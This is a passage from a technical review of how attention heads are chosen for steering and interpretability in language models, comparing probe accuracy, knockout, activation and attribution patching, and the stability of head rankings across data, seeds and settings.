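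Δ = change in [log P(safe program) − log P(vulnerable program)]

with each log-probability divided by the program's length. A negative Δ means that the head normally favors safe code.

Probe rank had almost no relationship with Δ, with Spearman correlations between −0.072 and +0.023 across the five types. For each type, the head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy, so selecting the top 32 heads by probe accuracy would have missed it.

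However, Yan and Yao ran knockout only on the 256 heads with the best probes, a quarter of the model's heads. Restricting the range this way weakens a correlation. If two normally distributed scores had a correlation of 0.3 across all heads, it would be about 0.15 within the top quarter. A correlation of 0.2 would shrink to 0.10, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 256 heads. The results are hard to reconcile with a strong relationship across the whole model, but they don't rule out a weak one.

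Another problem is that the correlation uses the signed value of Δ, so readable heads that strongly favor safe code and those that strongly favor vulnerable code can offset each other. The correlation could then be near zero even if readable heads had larger effects than other heads. Correlating probe accuracy with the absolute value of Δ would test whether they do.

This objection does not apply to the positions of the most influential heads. If influence were unrelated to readability within the shortlist, the top head by influence would be equally likely to have any readability rank from 1 to 256. The chance that all five would fall outside the first 63 is about 24%, so their positions are roughly what unrelated rankings would produce. Five heads are too few to conclude much more.

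Noise in the probe ranking also limits how well any other score can correlate with it, and the effect differs between types. For types with about 400 pairs, a fifth of them held out, the standard error of one probe's accuracy is nearly 4 points. For path traversal, no head reached 65% accuracy, so the order of the 256 shortlisted heads may be mostly chance. For certificate validation, 960 of the 1,024 heads passed 65%, and the top 256 may not differ much from the next 256.

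### Steering the two sets of heads

Yan and Yao then steered the heads each rule selected, using mean-difference vectors for both rules. They tried four values of K and five steering strengths, and reported the setting with the best joint score, C(1 − V), for each rule. V is the share of programs CodeQL flags as vulnerable, and C is the share a GPT-4.1 judge rates as working correctly. All figures are percentages.

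| Vulnerability type | V: unsteered | V: probe heads | V: knockout heads | C: unsteered | C: probe heads | C: knockout heads | Joint: unsteered | Joint: probe heads | Joint: knockout heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 | 34.3 | 27.1 | 72.9 | 77.1 | 54.3 | 48.9 | 50.6 | 39.6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 | 52.9 | 17.6 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 40.7 | 42.4 | 64.6 |
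| Code injection | 51.0 | 45.1 | 33.3 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 9.8 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 6.5 |
| Certificate validation | 5.9 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 55.2 | 60.8 | 38.8 | 49.8 | 56.0 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 | 58.8 | 70.6 | 54.9 | 20.8 | 54.0 | 44.1 |

Steering the knockout-selected heads gave the lower vulnerability rate for all five vulnerability types, although for certificate validation, steering either set of heads made the model slightly less safe than it was unedited. The gap between the two selection rules averages 12.0 points. Yan and Yao report 14.6, which matches the table only without certificate validation. More than half of the total gap comes from cross-site scripting, where the difference was 18 programs out of 51. The difference was one program for certificate validation and two for deserialization.

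Probe-selected heads had higher joint scores in three of the five types, and knockout-selected heads in the other two. Both rules average 42.2 across the five types, compared with 32.3 without steering. Adding a mean-difference vector to the whole residual stream at one layer, which requires no choice of heads, averages 43.6.

Some of the extra safety from editing the knockout-selected heads therefore came with more broken code. Since Yan and Yao chose each setting by the joint score, the table doesn't show how far a stronger edit to the probe-selected heads could have reduced vulnerabilities. They also chose the settings on the same questions they used for evaluation. This inflates the results for both rules, and with only 51 to 70 questions per type, it could easily change which rule scores higher.

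The shortlist also affects the comparison, because every head selected by knockout had already passed a probe filter. The test therefore compares knockout among fairly readable heads with selection by readability alone. Readable heads tend to have cleaner mean-difference vectors, so the filter may have helped the knockout set. It also kept influential heads with poor probes out of both sets. The results support using a probe to shortlist heads and knockout to choose among them, at least when reducing vulnerabilities matters more than keeping the code correct, but they provide no evidence about knockout on its own.

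Yan and Yao report that random heads did not reduce vulnerabilities, but they give no figures.

The same rule can also select different heads when the outcome changes. In their final method, Yan and Yao used knockout twice, once to find heads that affect safety and once to find heads that affect correctness. The two lists shared 4 of 32 heads for path traversal, 10 of 32 for cross-site scripting, 2 of 32 for certificate validation, 16 of 64 for code injection and 25 of 64 for deserialization. Lists drawn at random from the whole model would share about one head out of 32 or four out of 64. The overlaps are mostly higher than that, but most of the heads differ in every case. Someone who compares two criteria using different outcomes could easily mistake the effect of the outcome for a disagreement between the criteria.

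### Counting shared heads

Opiełka and colleagues counted how many heads a descriptive criterion shares with activation patching. They used seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals, and presented each one as open-ended English questions, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. Their descriptive score works as follows:

1. Record a head's output on 1,050 prompts and compute the cosine similarity between every two outputs.
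2. Mark each pair of prompts as 1 if they involve the same relation, whatever the format, and 0 otherwise.
3. Score the head by the rank correlation between the similarities and the marks.

A head scores highly if its outputs for antonym prompts are similar across languages and formats. This criterion is stricter than probe accuracy, because a probe trained on one format could be perfectly accurate on a head whose outputs are quite different in another format.

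For patching, they scrambled the examples in a prompt so that the examples no longer illustrated the relation, inserted the head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. The last column of the table shows the overlap expected between two random sets of 100 heads.

| Model | Heads in the model | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 50 | Shared in top 100 | Expected in top 100 |
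|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2.0 |

Opiełka and colleagues describe the two sets as largely distinct, which is clearly true of the short lists used in steering. At K = 100, however, the overlap is about three times the level expected by chance in three of the models and more than six times that level in the fourth.

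Much of that excess may arise because both rules favor similar layers, and two random sets drawn from the same layers overlap more than two drawn from the whole model. If both rules picked heads at random from the same third of the layers, they would share about 29, 6, 38 and 6 heads, close to the actual counts in every model except Qwen 2.5 72B. Within the layers they favor, the rules seem to select the same heads hardly more often than chance.

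Both sets of heads were useful for steering, but which worked better depended on whether the edit had to work in a new format. Opiełka and colleagues added up each set's average outputs and inserted the total into the residual stream. Vectors from the patching-selected heads had the larger effect when the prompts used to build them had the same format as the test. For the antonym of "salty", a vector built from these heads on English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but one built on multiple-choice questions mostly promoted an opening bracket. Vectors from the descriptive heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when built on English questions and 35 when built on multiple-choice questions.

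Descriptive heads can be important even when the overlap is low. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, removed heads in order of each score from 17 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and measured accuracy at completing abstract patterns. Removing the heads ranked highest by patching effects lowered accuracy by up to 43 points more than removing random heads. Removing those ranked highest by a similar descriptive score lowered it by up to 21 points more than random removal, and did more damage than random removal in all 17 models.

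Other descriptive scores do worse. Pinier and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely their outputs resembled human brain recordings from the same task, and the average rank correlation with patching effects was 0.017. Some of the most brain-like heads attended mainly to the one symbol in a sequence that appeared only once. Removing heads with that attention profile generally reduced the models' accuracy less than removing random heads. Selecting heads by what they attend to can therefore be worse than selecting at random, at least for finding heads the model needs.

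*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports a comparison more favorable to indirect scores. It takes the ten heads with the highest "routing" scores on each of nine tasks and checks how many are among the 100 heads with the largest measured effects. In the main model, 31 of the 90 were in the top 100 by mean ablation and 32 by activation patching, compared with about 9 expected for random heads. The heads selected by routing score cluster in particular layers, so part of this agreement may again be about layers rather than individual heads.

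### Where two criteria do agree

Attribution patching and activation patching agree much better, as expected, since attribution patching is an estimate of activation patching. On Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues found that the two shared 95% of their top 20 heads and that their scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.983.

Most heads have almost no effect, so both figures mainly reflect the few heads with large effects. A rank correlation weights every head equally, including the many near zero, whose order is mostly noise. The overlap in the top K is therefore more useful for choosing heads. This is also a reason not to rely too heavily on Yan and Yao's rank correlations, which don't directly show how many of the top 32 heads their two rules share.

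*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) also reports that attribution and activation patching largely agree on the top heads in a model that processes images and text. But they can disagree, as in Zhang and Wang's GPT-2 experiment, where the gradient estimate badly underestimated an important head's effect.

Two scores that both consider the output can still disagree about particular layers. In Gemma-3-12B, Gema and colleagues found that LOCOS, which scores what a head writes directly toward the answer, gave high ranks to several first-layer heads that single-head interventions did not flag. They suggest that other heads may compensate when one of these is disabled, so the intervention underrates it. It is also plausible that LOCOS overrates these heads. Whatever a first-layer head writes passes through every later layer before it reaches the output, so a score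 that ignores those layers is least reliable for the first layer.

Published work compares the results of choosing heads by LoFiT and by probe accuracy, but doesn't report how many heads the two rules share on the same task. Yin and colleagues do report that LoFiT's selections for different tasks share less than a third of their heads. The small gap in accuracy between the two rules doesn't show whether they select the same heads, because trained edits at quite different heads can work equally well.

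### Several kinds of evidence about the same head

Comparing rankings shows how often two criteria agree. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, instead applied several tests to the same heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were simple ones, such as arithmetic, comparing numbers and working out clock times. Quirke asked four questions about a head:

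1. Necessity: does zeroing the head damage this task more than the others?
2. Decodability: can a simple classifier read the task from the head's output?
3. Repair: after zeroing, does restoring the original output in the same prompt undo the damage?
4. Transfer: does moving the output into another prompt make the model do the first prompt's computation there?

Quirke chose heads by the first test, taking up to five per task. A classifier that read the five heads together identified the task with 76% to 93% accuracy. This result may not contradict Yan and Yao, even though the influential heads were readable too, because Quirke ran no classifier on the heads that failed the first test. If most heads in these models carry information about the task, as in Cai and colleagues' experiments, any five heads might have done as well.

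The results for individual heads varied more. For number comparison in Mistral-7B, the classifier used the head that ranked first by ablation and identified which of five comparisons the prompt asked for only 4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For questions about digits in Llama-3-8B, its accuracy with the top-ranked head was 92%. Choosing heads by how well a probe could tell the computations apart would probably have selected the Llama head and missed the Mistral one.

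Passing the first three tests did not predict success on the fourth. In Qwen2.5-7B, restoring one head's output in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage to clock-time problems. Quirke then moved that head's output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. But moving the output from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying general context and not the instruction to add.

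None of the heads or sets of heads that Quirke reports in detail passed the transfer test. This matters for steering because a vector computed from some prompts must have the intended effect on others. The negative result is limited because Quirke moved whole outputs between prompts instead of adding mean differences to them. The test might also miss some real effects, since a control vector known to work raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else.

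Quirke's repair test also shows how two versions of knockout can select different heads. Zeroing one Llama head at every token damaged the model's performance on questions about digits. Restoring the head's output only at the prompt tokens repaired all of the damage, so the head matters only while the model processes the prompt. Yan and Yao zeroed heads only at response tokens, which would have given this head a score near zero. Many steering methods also intervene only at the tokens the model generates, so a knockout test at those tokens is more relevant to them.

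## Whether a ranking survives new data, seeds and settings

Some of the disagreement between criteria may be noise, because even the same criterion can rank heads differently when the examples, random seed, prompt format or details of the measurement change. Most published tests of ranking stability cover knockout, patching and gradient scores. Comparable tests of probe accuracy are hard to find, but researchers can calculate its sampling error directly.

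### Sampling error in probe accuracy

Suppose two heads have true probe accuracies p₁ and p₂, with p₁ higher, and a researcher measures both on n validation examples. If their errors are independent, the better head comes out ahead with a probability of about

Φ( (p₁ − p₂) / √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n) )

For accuracies of 80% and 78%, this is 64% with 100 examples and 86% with 1,000.

In practice, researchers test all the heads on the same examples, and two probes tend to fail on the same difficult ones. Only the examples on which the probes disagree affect their order. If their errors were independent, these two probes would disagree on 33% of examples. If they disagree on only 17%, the better head ranks higher 69% of the time with 100 examples and 94% of the time with 1,000.

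Examples can also resemble one another, which makes the ranking less reliable. TruthfulQA has about seven answers per question, so setting aside a fifth of the questions for validation gives about 1,180 answers from 163 questions. If a probe's results on answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, those 1,180 answers provide about as much information as 530 independent ones. Training the probe on different examples would also change its weights, adding variation that these calculations leave out.

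### The cutoff and the top of the list

A top-K list is less stable than a comparison of two heads suggests, because many heads usually score close to the cutoff. Suppose the true accuracies of 1,024 heads follow a bell curve centered on 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Near the cutoff for the top 48, each percentage point contains about 20 heads, while the standard error of one score is nearly 5 points with 100 examples. Rankings from two independent validation sets of that size would share about 12 of their top 48 heads, and rankings from two sets of 1,000 examples would share about 31. The hundreds of perfect probes that Cai and colleagues found are an extreme case of the same problem.

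An unstable list can still be good if the heads near the cutoff are almost equally good, because swapping some for others then makes little difference. This may be why Li and colleagues could find useful heads with 40 samples. The instability matters more to someone who wants to interpret the selected heads.

Choosing the heads with the highest probe accuracies also inflates those accuracies, just as selection inflates the measured effects of planned edits. If all 1,024 heads had a true accuracy of 70%, the best one would score about 84% on 100 examples by luck, and about 70% on new ones. The inflation is much smaller with more data. Li and colleagues' best head scored 83.3% on nearly 1,200 answers, and luck could account for about 3 points of that at most if the answers were independent. The usual remedy is to choose heads on one set of examples and report their scores on another.

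No published test seems to measure how a probe-accuracy ranking changes with the seed or the number of examples. *HalluTracer* (2026), which uses per-head probes to detect false answers, does report how close the heads' scores are. It measures AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other. In each of three models, the standard deviation of AUROC across heads was less than 8% of the mean. The probes were scored on their training data, so overfitting may hide some of the differences between heads.

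Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, ranked the 32 head positions of LLaMA-7B by how well their attention patterns guided a decoding method. The top three positions varied across five random subsets of 100 TruthfulQA questions, although the same position came first in three of the five subsets.

### A knockout ranking on fresh examples

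Knockout scores can be much more stable. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on prompts that list four unrelated words and then repeat the first three, so that the model should write the fourth. Huang split 200 prompts in half, zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn, and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct word fell. The rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.974.

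Huang then took the five heads with the largest effects in the first half and measured their effects in the second. Zeroing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers as the selected five. None of 1,000 random sets matched the selected five. Huang didn't use the second half to select the heads, so selection bias can't explain the gap.

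The setup favored a stable ranking. All the prompts followed one template, and the ranking used log-probability, which measures how much each prompt was affected, not just whether the answer was right. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the prompts right, so a ranking by accuracy would have missed many smaller effects. Huang tested only one way of splitting the prompts, but the correlation was also high (0.957) in DistilGPT2, a smaller model.

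A stable ranking can still select heads that the model needs for almost every task. To check for this, Huang measured how intervening on the same five heads affected addition problems. The intervention lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.273 nats, two thirds of its effect on copying. The difference between the two effects was 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets of heads, but the result was not conclusive (p = 0.078). In a rerun with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

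Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage could plausibly affect any task. But the addition test is imperfect because GPT-2 solved none of the problems even with all its heads intact. In DistilGPT2, the effect was clearly specific to copying, with a difference of 0.492 nats out of 0.586 (p = 0.001).

### New seeds, prompts and models

For learned scaling factors, Yin and colleagues averaged LoFiT's results over two seeds, but there seems to be no published count of how many heads LoFiT selects again under a new seed. The closest evidence comes from *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a defense against prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. It multiplies each selected head's output by a positive number that depends on the input, and trains the selection and the multipliers together.

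The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets of heads as the number in both divided by the number in either. Across three seeds the mean was 0.583, so two runs shared about 74% of their selected heads on average, compared with 20% by chance. The method selected a fifth of all heads, and a list of 3% might well overlap less.

Unstable selection may be a sign that an edit won't work. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) scores heads in image models using learned dictionaries of features. For one model, retraining the dictionaries with new seeds gave rankings with correlations of at least 0.989. For another, the overlap between two runs fell to 0.25 in the deepest selected layer, and the intervention had no effect. The paper interprets this as a sign that the second model had no localized circuit, which is plausible but rests on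 that model alone.

Changing the prompt format can change the ranking substantially. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compares heads selected with worked examples to heads selected with written instructions. The heads that mattered most for instructions played only a minor role when the prompt gave examples, and the heads selected with examples were less useful for instructions. Researchers should therefore select heads using the prompt format that the steered model will receive.

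Even with a fixed format, a single question is a poor basis for selecting heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports selecting heads by patching separately for each of 32 questions. The selections covered 89 to 99 different heads in total, compared with 175 to 186 for random selections. Some heads recurred often, but many appeared for only some questions.

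The random baseline also needs several seeds. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tests eight additional random sets of heads in each of two models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B. Removing different sets gave results within about one percentage point of each other in OLMo 1B, but in Pythia 1B the results depended heavily on which heads were drawn. The paper recommends at least five seeds when a random set has a large or unexpected effect.

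A ranking may not survive further training of the model. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* compares two versions of a model after reinforcement learning, one dense and one 75% sparse. Across nine tasks, the average Jaccard index between their top-ten lists of heads was 0.00585, about the level expected by chance. The average would be the same if the two versions shared one head on one task and none on the other eight.

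Rankings can be much steadier within an ordinary training run. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) describes choosing, from 144 heads, 36 whose attention a fixed pattern could replace. The selections made a quarter of the way and halfway through training shared 30 or 31 heads, compared with about 13 expected from their layers alone. A list of heads can't carry over to a model trained separately from scratch, because head numbering is arbitrary. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) reports that heads in the middle layers vary most between such models.

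### Changing how the score is measured

A small change in the code can produce a very different ranking. Huang found an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output after the output projection W_O. The projection had already mixed the heads together, so the program removed part of every head's output. Its scores had a correlation of 0.057 with those from correct knockout, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

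A ranking can also depend on legitimate choices, such as which prompts to use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested patching scores for the edges between components. In GPT-2 small, an edge's exact patching effect varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean, while for gradient estimates the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce these to standard errors of about 5% and 10% of the mean, so variation between prompts need not make a ranking unreliable unless many edges have similar scores.

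The selected edges nevertheless changed a great deal. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts with replacement, pairs of selections had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. The index was 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts and 0.790 when they generated new datasets. New datasets should cause about as much sampling error as resampling an old one, so the 0.561 may partly reflect how the resampling worked.

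Changing the method had larger effects. On the name-completion task, two variants of attribution patching selected 9 and 6 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with only one edge in common. The lists are short and the number of possible edges is very large, so rankings of whole heads are probably more stable. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring a Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two lists of 48 heads would have to share at least 43 to meet that threshold.

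### Selecting a whole set and testing its reuse

All these rankings score components one at a time. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* instead scores sets of heads, and then tests how far a set's influence depends on the settings used to select it. The prompts contain 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and ask the model to choose between two words, neither of which is correct. Raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 changes the model's preference by an amount Δ. A set of heads gets two scores:

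removal = 1 − |Δ_ablated| / |Δ|

recovery = 1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|

Δ_ablated is the change that remains after zeroing the whole set. Γ is how far the preference moves when patching replaces the set's outputs with their averages over prompts with the other count. The researchers patch in both directions between high and low counts and average the two recovery scores. If Δ is 2 and zeroing the set leaves 0.4, removal is 0.8. With the same Δ, recovery is 0.75 whether patching moves the preference by 1.5 or overshoots to 2.5.

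The search shortlists 48 heads and selects up to 12 of them, each time adding the head that most improves the whole set's average of removal and recovery. When the researchers tried every combination within pools of eight heads, adding a head lowered the joint score in 17% to 31% of cases.

The search improved recovery by 0.083 to 0.111 in three of four symbol orderings compared with ranking heads by how much their direct contribution to the answer changed, but it reduced removal by 0.018 to 0.049. The two methods optimize different scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much joint selection helps by itself.

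In Pythia-410M, the selected sets of 1 to 12 heads removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect. The researchers then kept the same heads and changed the settings.

| What changed | Result with the same heads |
|---|---|
| Numbers of Bs and Cs | Removal of 0.61 to 0.84 |
| Wording around the symbols | Removal of 0.64 to 0.93 |
| Order of the symbols (eight heads) | Recovery of −0.84 to 0.89 |
| Answer words changed to "yes" and "no" | Removal of 0.77, against 0.81 for newly selected heads |
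| Answer words changed to "cat" and "dog" | Removal of 0.38, against 0.64 for newly selected heads |
| Replacement values (eight methods) | Lowest removal of 0.52 to 0.81, depending on the order |

The order of the symbols mattered most. A negative recovery means that patching left the preference further from its target than it was without patching. With 256 random pairs of answer words, only 6% of the tests reached both a removal of 0.85 and a recovery of 0.70. That standard is demanding, and one of the four original sets also missed it.

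Repeating a selection under new seeds can make it look more stable than it is if the prompts stay the same. For three of the orderings, five seeds produced identical sets of heads, but the prompts were also identical, so the runs could hardly have differed. For the random ordering, where the prompts changed, the pairwise Jaccard index among three of the sets ranged from 0.56 to 0.86.

The paper also proves how much data guarantees a correct shortlist of the top m heads under its initial single-head score. Let ν measure how much a head's score varies between pairs of prompts. With n independent pairs and N heads, the shortlist is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the true scores at ranks m and m + 1 differ by more than

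2ν √(2 log(2N/δ) / n)

With 384 heads and a 5% chance of error, about 7,700 pairs are sufficient for a gap of 0.1ν. With 1,024 heads, about 8,500 are sufficient, so the size of the gap matters far more than the number of heads. Fewer pairs may often be enough.

To check for selection bias, the researchers randomly swapped the high-count and low-count labels within pairs and chose the best heads again from the swapped data, repeating this 99 times. None of these selections scored as well as the real one (p = 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 repetitions). They could run this test only for the random ordering, because the other orderings had too few distinct prompts.

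Heads selected on symbolic prompts also had some effect on a task in ordinary language, in which the model reads 16 short reports and decides which of two states more of them support. Zeroing eight heads selected only on symbolic prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 points for eight heads selected on the reports themselves.
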